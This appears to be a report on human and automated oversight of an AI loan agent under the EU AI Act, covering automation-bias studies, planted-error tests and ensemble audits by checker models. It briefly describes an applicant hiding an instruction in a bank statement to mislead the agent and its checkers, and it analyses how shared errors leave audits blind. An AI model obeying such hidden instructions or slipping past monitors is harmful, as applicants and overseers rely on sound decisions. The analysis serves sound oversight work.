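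*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the experiment closest to the loan agent case. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier added up numbers and played a lending game, so the researchers knew how well each had done at both.

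Some participants decided alone. Others received recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans, but those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. Participants were warned and were completely free to override the AI, which is much of what Article 14(4) requires, but this did not stop the discrimination.

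Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. However, participants were no better at rejecting discriminatory advice than other advice.

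Participants in the experiment had a few euros at stake and saw six facts about each applicant but no documents. A credit officer who could examine a bank statement might do better. In follow-up interviews, though, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the system. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

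People have complied far more in other settings. The figure in TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* comes from one hiring experiment. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. When candidates are that similar, no single biased recommendation looks like a mistake. An officer who reviews one refusal at a time has the same problem, which is another reason to give officers statistics on all the agent's decisions.

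Overrides can also add bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a case in which a model predicts that an applicant is a good risk but marks the prediction as uncertain, and the lender refuses the loan. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, that group fares worse than under the model alone. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, but an older experiment is consistent with it. Green and Chen (2019), as described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score did not make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it increased the decisions' racial disparity. A bank should therefore check its officers' overrides for bias as well as the agent's refusals.

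### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Medical experiments measure error-catching more directly, because the researchers know which answers are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

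| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of those cases wrong. The size of the drop would probably be different in hospitals, because real systems are wrong much less often than the one in the study, and nobody's health depended on the study's answers.

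A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. The study was small and used an unusually high number of AI errors, but it suggests that bank officers who also see cases that no automated checker has flagged may take the missing flag as a sign that nothing is wrong.

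Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but a bank could not assume that a similar course would protect its officers.

Results with agents are similar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, failed visibly, or contained a defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects but were still highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

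The translator's refusal was also a silent defect, because nothing crashed and the officer's screen showed an ordinary low score. A provider could make many such defects visible, for instance by showing a red warning when the income table and the deposits don't match.

Overseers may also become less careful as a system improves. Regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described checking less after repeated success. In the formal model in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better AI can produce a worse combined result. Loan officers might therefore catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes when it makes fewer of them.

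### When people improve on the system

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

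The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled papers, with the same design and an equally accurate AI, illustrate this.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
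| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the likely explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average, which is a problem for providers who rely on explanations to make oversight effective. However, the results varied widely between experiments, and almost all of the systems were older than today's agents.

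Lenders have reason to think that algorithms sometimes make better decisions than people. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit per loan than human underwriters and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

Loan officers can still be useful. Profit and defaults reveal little about wrongful refusals, and Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to people's rights, not to maximise average accuracy. Officers who review only refusals can correct wrongful ones, but they can also approve loans that should have been refused. A bank might reasonably accept some bad loans in order to correct more wrongful refusals.

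Loan officers also seem to contribute more when they have information that the system lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more "soft information", which is hard to put into a database. They added less where their own interests conflicted with the company's. Similarly, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but information about the patient's context did.

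How lenders ask loan officers to work also affects their decisions. In a field experiment reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), loan officers decided more accurately and fairly when the researchers encouraged them to question the algorithm's recommendations, according to Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company did best when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations, a combination that also reduced gender bias.

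For the loan agent, this favours an officer who can phone a freelancer and ask why no income arrived in March. An officer who sees only the agent's table and score can only offer a second opinion on the same figures.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

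| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in detection was statistically significant. There was no statistically significant difference in cancers found between screenings, but the result met the trial's own standard for showing that AI support was not materially worse. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in an earlier analysis of the trial.

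The way the AI was used may explain the result. It sorted examinations by risk and sent low-risk ones to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, so a person still read every image and the extra attention went where it was most useful. The AI also marked suspicious spots. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a finished diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Sánchez suggests this is one reason AI helps with detection but did not help in a trial of open-ended diagnosis, where 50 physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody has tested Sánchez's explanation directly.

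The radiologists in Sweden were moderately to highly experienced, and ecancer notes that less experienced readers might not do as well. The screening programme also finds out about many of the cancers it misses, because they usually become apparent later, whereas a bank gets no such feedback on people it wrongly refused.

The trial had no group of women screened by AI alone, so its results show that AI can help radiologists find cancer but not how often radiologists correct the AI. It also covered only one country, one AI system and one type of mammography device.

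A bank could still copy parts of the design. The loan agent could point to the line in the statement that led to a refusal, and send the refusals with the most at stake to two officers. Some screening programmes go further and have radiologists judge the image before they see the AI's result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which examinations above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked them out. If loan officers recorded their own view of an application before seeing the agent's decision, they could not simply adopt that decision. This would take longer but may be worthwhile. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses, groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone because the two made different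 errors.

### More code and less review

AI can greatly increase the amount of work people have to review, as it has in software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). Ten months later, the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share that reversed an earlier change did not rise.

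It would be easy to conclude that review had kept up, but people were reviewing less.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The company's pull requests had also roughly tripled in number, so about nine times as many as before had no human review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

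Reversals are an incomplete measure of review because someone must notice a defect before reversing the change that caused it. Developers may also repair a defect with a new change, or keep code that works but is hard to maintain. He et al. looked for extra repairs after AI-written changes and found none, but they describe the check as coarse. They interpret the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but do not rule out slower damage.

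The figures are also consistent with a more favourable explanation, that the AI reviewers caught the defects people no longer looked for. The study cannot distinguish this from defects going undetected. A bank would face the same uncertainty if it judged its officers by how many refusals it later reversed. Applicants who do not know that their income was misread have no reason to complain, so the bank could reverse few refusals even if its officers missed nearly every error.

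Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a code-sharing site. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how reviewers treat its code.

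### Checklists and experiments

Since oversight works in some settings and fails in others, a provider needs evidence about its own system. A checklist is the easiest way to start, and *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a detailed one based on Article 14(4). Its questions include which design choices reduce automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether overseers can correct parsing errors.

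Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had a warning about bias, a breakdown of how the AI graded each characteristic, and the power to override it. This set-up would have met several requirements on an oversight checklist, but it did not prevent the discrimination.

As an alternative to a checklist, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes having overseers work with the system for a set period and measuring whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. A provider can also compare several designs to see which helps most. These experiments need people trained in psychology or user research, and a result for hiring may not hold for lending. As a compromise, the paper suggests running an experiment only if the checklist is inconclusive. That seems too lenient for a system like the loan agent, since a checklist can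 give a clear answer that is wrong about what officers do.

Setting a pass mark is harder than running the experiment because some goals have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Without a concrete standard, almost any oversight arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best available option.

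A useful result also has to include how much human work is needed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases for one system and 29.6% for the other.

### A planted-error test for the loan agent

Suppose the provider and the bank want to know whether officers catch the loan agent's wrongful refusals. In the earlier accuracy test, 20 of the agent's 90 refusals were wrong. A test with 360 refusals, about ten days' work for two officers, would have the same error rate if 80 were wrong.

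1. The bank collects wrong refusals whose correct answer it knows. As many as possible should be mistakes the agent has really made, and the rest should cover different causes, such as a misread number, a missing page or another person's credit record.
2. It mixes them with correct refusals in a copy of the normal system. Officers know that tests take place but not how many refusals are wrong.
3. Officers work with their usual screen, workload and time limits. The system records which documents they open, how long they take and what they decide.
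4. At least six weeks later, the same officers assess the same applications without seeing the agent's decision. Half of the officers do the two rounds in the opposite order.

The six-week gap comes from *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. In that study, radiologists read the same examinations with and without AI, and did not know how many showed cancer. The results for the loan agent might look like this when officers can see its decision.

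| | Officers overturn | Officers uphold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 56 | 24 | 80 |
| Correct refusal | 28 | 252 | 280 |

The officers catch 70% of the wrong refusals (95% confidence interval about 59% to 79%) and overturn 10% of the correct ones. The bank needs both figures because an officer who overturned every refusal would catch every error.

At these rates, a bank with 100,000 applications a year would have 2,000 wrongful refusals before review. Officers would correct 1,400 of them and miss 600. They would also approve about 700 loans to people who could not repay.

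The round without the agent's decision helps explain the misses. If officers judged 72 of the 80 applications correctly in that round, seeing the agent's decision probably caused many of the misses, and the bank should consider hiding it until officers have recorded their own view. If they again got only 56 right, automation bias is not the main problem, and they may need better documents, more time or more training.

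The bank and the provider should agree on the pass mark before the test, and could base it on the harm they are prepared to accept. If they decided that no more than 300 wrongful refusals a year should get past the officers, the officers would have to catch at least 85%. For the bank and the provider to be reasonably sure of that rate from a test with 80 planted errors, the officers would need to catch at least 75. The Act does not set the limit of 300, and an applicant might well think it too high.

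The test is likely to overstate how well the officers catch errors. They may concentrate harder because they know about the test, and the bank can plant only errors that somebody has already recognised. It cannot plant a wrongful refusal based on a misjudgement it shares with the agent, for instance about how risky freelancers are.

Officers may also pay less attention if the agent improves and errors become rare. If one case in 100 were a wrong refusal, they would see one about every three days, and a test with 80 errors would take 8,000 cases. The bank could instead add one invented applicant to the real queue each day for 80 working days. Spain's supervisory agency would allow planted errors only in test environments, because of the danger to real applicants. Invented applicants largely avoid that danger, but the bank should ask its own authority first and make sure the invented cases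 never reach a credit agency or the payment system.

Discrimination needs a separate test because a single refusal seldom reveals it. The bank can give officers pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or birthplace, show them the two versions weeks apart, and compare how often they overturn the refusal of each. If officers overturn refusals more often for applicants born in Germany than for those born in Italy with the same finances, the review is adding bias.

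## How an ensemble audit would be judged against each requirement

A planted-error test can measure both automated checkers and credit officers. It is less clear how much weight an authority assessing the loan agent would give to good results. The Act does not mention ensemble audits, and no authority or court appears to have ruled on one, so any assessment must rely largely on inference from the text.

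Suppose the software company builds an audit into the loan agent. Two language models from different developers and a conventional program that recalculates incomes check every decision before the letter goes out. If any of the three flags a decision, the system holds the letter for an officer.

### Checks of documents and tests of behaviour

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements and lists 66 ways to verify them. Each verification method is either a control or a test. A control examines documents, procedures or safeguards, for example by confirming that an operator can take over from the system. A test measures how something behaves. The paper also records whether each method applies to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

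Of the 66 methods, 53 are controls and 13 are tests. All seven methods for human oversight are controls, so an assessor who followed them, like one who used an oversight checklist, would not measure how often officers correctly override the loan agent.

The scheme does not mention ensemble audits, but parts of one would fit into it:

- running the checkers on live decisions is a test of the final product, similar to the scheme's continuous checks for anomalies;
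- measuring error rates on cases with known answers is also a test of the final product, and produces the validation evidence that belongs in the technical documentation;
- the written rule for combining verdicts and the instructions for handling flags are controls on the company's processes.

A provider that had only the rule and the instructions could prove that the audit existed, but not that it worked.

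Buscemi and colleagues do not present the scheme as binding or exhaustive. They illustrate it with one system, which detects cyberattacks on vehicles made by the Swedish company Scania. When a prediction is uncertain, the system alerts a person, much as the loan audit would. Several entries in the example describe what the developer should do rather than checks already completed, so the example does not yet show how well the scheme works in practice.

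### The requirements one by one

In the table, the second column summarises the Act's text. The other columns are inference.

| Requirement | What the text requires | What the audit could prove | What it could not prove | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life; test against thresholds set in advance | How often known kinds of error get past the checkers | That the provider has found every important risk | A list of risks, the checker meant to catch each one, and reasons for accepting what remains |
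| Documentation (Article 11) | Describe the system, its tests and its oversight measures before release | That the provider tested the checkers, and with what results | That the rest of the file is correct | A description of the audit as part of the system |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically | What each checker concluded, and when | What the agent read and did | The agent's own logs, the original documents and the officers' actions |
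| Human oversight (Article 14) | Enable people to oversee the system effectively during use | That flagged cases reach an officer | That officers judge them well, or that unflagged cases are sound | A planted-error test of officers and a random sample of unflagged cases |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level and declare it | Roughly how many wrong decisions remain, if the checkers' own error rates are known | The agent's accuracy, if the only evidence is that the checkers agree | Cases with answers established without the checkers |
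| Robustness (Article 15) | Be as resilient as possible to errors and faults | That the audit catches particular faults | Resilience to faults that mislead the agent and the checkers alike | Tests with damaged documents, hidden instructions and failed checkers |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | That the rate of flags has changed | Why it has changed | Regular retests on fixed cases, fresh samples and complaints |

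An audit can also create risks that the provider must assess under Article 9. Officers may assume that an unflagged decision is sound, or an applicant may mislead the agent and both language models by hiding an instruction in a bank statement. In AGORA's copy of the Act, the definition of foreseeable misuse expressly includes misuse resulting from interaction with other AI systems.

The provider should log each checker's verdict and version, and the evidence it received, because a checker given only the agent's faulty table would have passed the translator's refusal.

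A provider could most easily claim too much about accuracy. An agent is not necessarily 98% accurate just because the three checkers pass 98% of its decisions. The Act defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system. It does not define "independent", but a provider that used the checkers' verdicts as the correct answers would struggle to call the evaluation independent, especially if the checkers resembled the agent's model.

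If the provider knows the audit's own error rates, it can estimate the agent's:

agent's error rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the audit misses 6% of wrong decisions, flags 3% of sound ones, and flags 482 of 10,000 decisions in total. The formula gives an error rate of (0.0482 − 0.03) ÷ 0.91, or 2%.

The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. If an update to one checker raises that rate from 3% to 4%, the audit will flag 580 decisions. A provider still using 3% would then calculate an error rate of 3.1%, even though the agent had not changed.

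The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose the agent starts making a new kind of error in 1% of all decisions, and every checker shares it. The true error rate rises from 2% to 3%, but a provider that watched only the flags would miss the increase, because their number falls slightly, from 482 to 479. It falls because the audit no longer raises false alarms on those cases.

An audit is arguably a form of the technical redundancy that Article 15(4) mentions under robustness. The provider still has to find out what happens when part of the audit fails. If a supplier's server does not respond, the system should hold the letter rather than count the missing verdict as a pass. Buscemi and colleagues include fault injection among their tests, and the provider could do the same by switching off one checker at a time.

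### Monitoring after release

The European Commission's copy of the amended *Article 72* requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies. Where relevant, they must also analyse its interaction with other AI systems. The text does not mention models that audit an agent, but their interaction with the agent seems clearly relevant.

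An ensemble audit suits this duty better than it suits any other in the table, because it examines every decision and can reveal a sudden change within hours. For example, if flags on self-employed applicants double after an update, the provider has a reason to investigate at once. The provider can rerun the agent and the checkers on a fixed set of old cases to find out which has changed. It also needs fresh cases, because a fixed set cannot contain new kinds of error.

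The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If the audit revealed that the agent had unlawfully discriminated against a group of applicants, the provider would probably have to report this to the authorities under Article 73 and investigate it.

The Commission must adopt guidance on the monitoring plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for the loan agent. A bank that builds its own agent can integrate the plan into the monitoring it already does under financial services law, if this gives equivalent protection.

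Article 72's start date is slightly unclear. Digital Policy Alert records that it has applied to some Annex I systems since 2 August 2026, but the loan agent's provider probably has no duty under it before 2 December 2027, for the same reason that applicants probably cannot yet rely on Article 86.

### Whether supervising the audit counts as oversight

Article 14(1) requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so an ensemble audit cannot be the overseer, however accurate it is. For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a match, and two models that confirm it cannot replace them.

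It is fairly safe to infer that an audit may *support* human oversight. Article 14(3) allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and Article 14(4)(a) requires that overseers be able to detect anomalies. A program that selects doubtful cases and holds them for an officer fits both provisions.

Supporters of automated checking could argue that a person who supervises the audit is overseeing the system. Article 14 does not require anyone to examine every output, and all overseers depend on instruments. Even an officer who reviews every refusal sees the loan agent's work only through a screen the provider designed. Someone who monitors a good audit, adjusts its thresholds and can stop the agent may have more control in practice than an officer who approves refusals within seconds.

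An audit that misses some wrongful refusals could still help officers correct more of them, by giving officers more time for each case. In the earlier example, officers who review all 9,000 refusals a year correct 1,400 of the 2,000 wrongful ones. Suppose an audit misses 5% of the wrongful refusals and flags 10% of the sound ones. Officers then review 2,600 cases. If they still catch 70% of the wrongful refusals they review, they correct 1,330, which is 70 fewer than before, but they have more than three times as long for each case. If the extra time raised their catch rate to 80%, they would correct 1,520.

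But if the checkers shared the agent's weaknesses and missed half of the wrongful refusals, officers with the same 80% catch rate would correct only 800. The person supervising the audit could not tell from the flags alone which situation applied.

The argument also fits some parts of Article 14(4) better than others. A person who sees only the audit's statistics can stop the agent and, to some extent, monitor it. They cannot interpret a score they never see, and they won't override a refusal they don't know about. They may rely too much on the audit as well as on the agent.

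A supporter could reasonably reply that Article 14(4) only requires the system to *enable* people to do these things. A supervisor who can open any case and reverse the decision has that ability, even if they seldom use it. On this reading, the supervisor needs access to the loan decisions themselves, not just the audit's results.

Supervising the audit can therefore probably be part of human oversight, but not all of it. At a minimum, the supervisor should be able to reverse any decision and stop the agent itself, and officers should regularly review a random sample of unflagged cases. An authority might well accept this arrangement for approvals, but it is riskier for refusals because AESIA prefers validation beforehand. An unflagged refusal would also remain a fully automated decision under the GDPR, no matter how many models had checked it.

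### What a credible audit file contains

There does not appear to be an official list of what an audit file should contain. Given the evidence on shared errors and human reviewers, a credible file for the loan agent would include:

- test cases with known answers, established by people who had not seen the checkers' verdicts, and an explanation of how they decided which refusals were wrong;
- the miss rate and false-alarm rate of each checker and of the whole audit, with confidence intervals, and with real and planted errors counted separately;
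- the same rates for groups of applicants who are at particular risk;
- the measured correlation between the checkers' errors, and the number of wrong decisions that all of them missed;
- the rule for combining verdicts, the date the provider fixed it, and what happens if a checker does not respond;
- the version of every model, its instructions and the evidence it receives;
- what officers did with the alerts, including how long they spent on each case and how often they changed the decision;
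- the results of officers' reviews of random unflagged decisions.

Officers must settle the correct answers before they see the checkers' verdicts. Otherwise, they may adopt the checkers' mistakes, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

The results of a test with 300 wrong decisions and 1,000 sound ones might look like this.

| | Result | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
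| Wrong decisions missed, all applicants | 15 of 300 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| Wrong decisions missed, self-employed | 9 of 60 | 15% | 8% to 26% |
| Wrong decisions missed, everyone else | 6 of 240 | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Sound decisions flagged | 90 of 1,000 | 9% | 7% to 11% |

If the provider had promised a miss rate below 10%, the audit would pass overall, but its miss rate for self-employed people might be far above 10%.

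Some comparisons require sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. According to the recitals to the Omnibus, the amended Act extends this permission to deployers, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. A bank could probably rely on this permission to check whether the audit misses more wrongful refusals of people from an ethnic minority.

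If the record of alerts shows that officers change only 5% of the flagged decisions, the audit may be raising too many false alarms, or the officers may be deferring to the agent. An assessor can tell which by including cases with known answers among the alerts.

### Whether the audit is itself regulated

The two language models in the audit, together with the software that runs them, meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The program that recalculates incomes by fixed rules probably does not, though it can be a component of an AI system.

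Whether the audit is high-risk matters more. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission's draft guidelines treat components as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence a decision. The loan audit determines which letters go out at once and which an officer reconsiders. On that reading, the audit is part of the high-risk loan agent, and the provider has to cover all three checkers in the same conformity assessment. This is an inference, because the draft does not discuss such audits.

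Hogan Lovells also sees some room in the draft to exclude purely procedural or preparatory functions, particularly if a company puts them into service independently. Suppose the bank buys a separate tool that examines last month's decisions and reports only overall error rates. The tool does not influence those decisions, so it is probably not part of the loan agent. But if its models reassess whether each applicant could repay, the tool arguably evaluates creditworthiness itself, which would make it high-risk. A tool that only compared copied figures with the original documents would be much easier to defend as not high-risk.

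The exception in Article 6(3) for systems that detect deviations from earlier decisions does not seem to cover an audit of a loan agent that decides alone. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a system under this exception must not replace or influence a completed *human* assessment without proper human review, and here there is no human assessment to compare. A checker that profiles applicants cannot use the exception in any case.

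The bank may also add an audit to an agent it has bought. If the audit only sends extra cases to officers, the bank probably does not become a provider. If the audit replaces the review that the provider's instructions require, the bank breaches those instructions and may also have substantially modified the system. A substantial modification would give the bank the provider's duties under Article 25(1).

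### What a checker's supplier owes the provider

If the software company rents a language model to use as a checker, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the supplier. The amended provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 25*, now expressly includes suppliers of AI models but does not specify what they have to hand over.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes categories of information for several of the Act's requirements. For a checker, they would include:

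- for risk management, the model's intended purpose, the risks the supplier has found and what it has done about them;
- for accuracy and robustness, the model's average performance, how much it varies and what might make it worse;
- for logging, whether the supplier keeps logs and how the provider can obtain them;
- for monitoring, prompt notice of updates and newly discovered weaknesses;
- for serious incidents, information about problems in other systems that use the same model.

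These are proposals, not law. The Centre on Regulation in Europe, the think tank that published the paper, acknowledges support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Some of Schnurr's other proposals would narrow suppliers' duties. For example, only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4), and suppliers could generally rule out high-risk uses in their terms.

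Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. The opt-out in Article 25(2) covers a different situation, in which someone turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one. A provider should still avoid a supplier whose terms forbid high-risk uses, because the provider may have to argue about the law before it gets any help.

Many companies rent models through a cloud platform and have no contract with the developer. Schnurr proposes that the provider ask the platform for information and the platform ask the developer. This seems practical, but the provider should set deadlines in its contract with the platform. Otherwise a warning about a faulty update could arrive weeks after the update.

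No supplier can tell the provider how many wrongful loan refusals its model will miss, because that depends on the agent, the documents and the other checkers, so the provider has to measure this itself. The supplier can provide relevant information, such as whether it trained its model on the output of the agent's model, but it may regard this as a trade secret. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets only in relation to paragraphs 2 and 3, but Schnurr points out that a recital extends the same concern to suppliers under paragraph 4.

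### When replacing a checker requires a new assessment

If the audit is part of the loan agent, an unplanned change to a checker is a substantial modification if it affects compliance, and the agent then needs a new conformity assessment. The Act's rules on substantial modification do not mention checkers either. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) suggests that official guidance should list the kinds of change that may affect compliance, including replaced safeguards, altered safety thresholds and new arrangements for human oversight.

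| Change | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The provider rewords the alert without changing when it appears | No new assessment |
| The provider replaces a checker with one that passes the tests set out in the initial assessment | Probably no new assessment |
| A supplier updates its model, and the audit misses noticeably more wrongful refusals | Probably a new assessment |
| The provider switches from flagging a decision on any objection to requiring a majority | Probably a new assessment, unless it had planned and tested this |
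| The provider lets the audit release refusals that officers used to review | Almost certainly a new assessment, unless it had planned this |

Schnurr draws on the Commission's *Blue Guide* to EU product rules, under which a company making a new assessment does not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification did not affect. If only one checker changes, the provider could reuse its earlier tests of the agent's accuracy but would have to retest the whole audit, because the new checker may share errors with the others.

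A change to the agent can also weaken an unchanged audit. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide when to raise an alarm. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system may perform worse because its developer validated it on the old scores.

Suppose a new model cuts a loan agent's errors from 200 to 120 in every 10,000 decisions, but the remaining errors are harder to recognise, so the checkers miss 20% of them instead of 5%. Unflagged errors then rise from 10 to 24. The provider should therefore retest the audit whenever it updates the agent, even if the agent has clearly improved.

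Small changes can also add up. If a supplier updates a checker every month and each update raises the audit's miss rate by half a percentage point, a 5% miss rate becomes 11% in a year, although no single update looks substantial. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reassessments to catch this, while acknowledging the extra burden on companies. Even without new guidance, a provider can compare each version with the results of the original assessment, as Nannini and colleagues recommend for agents.
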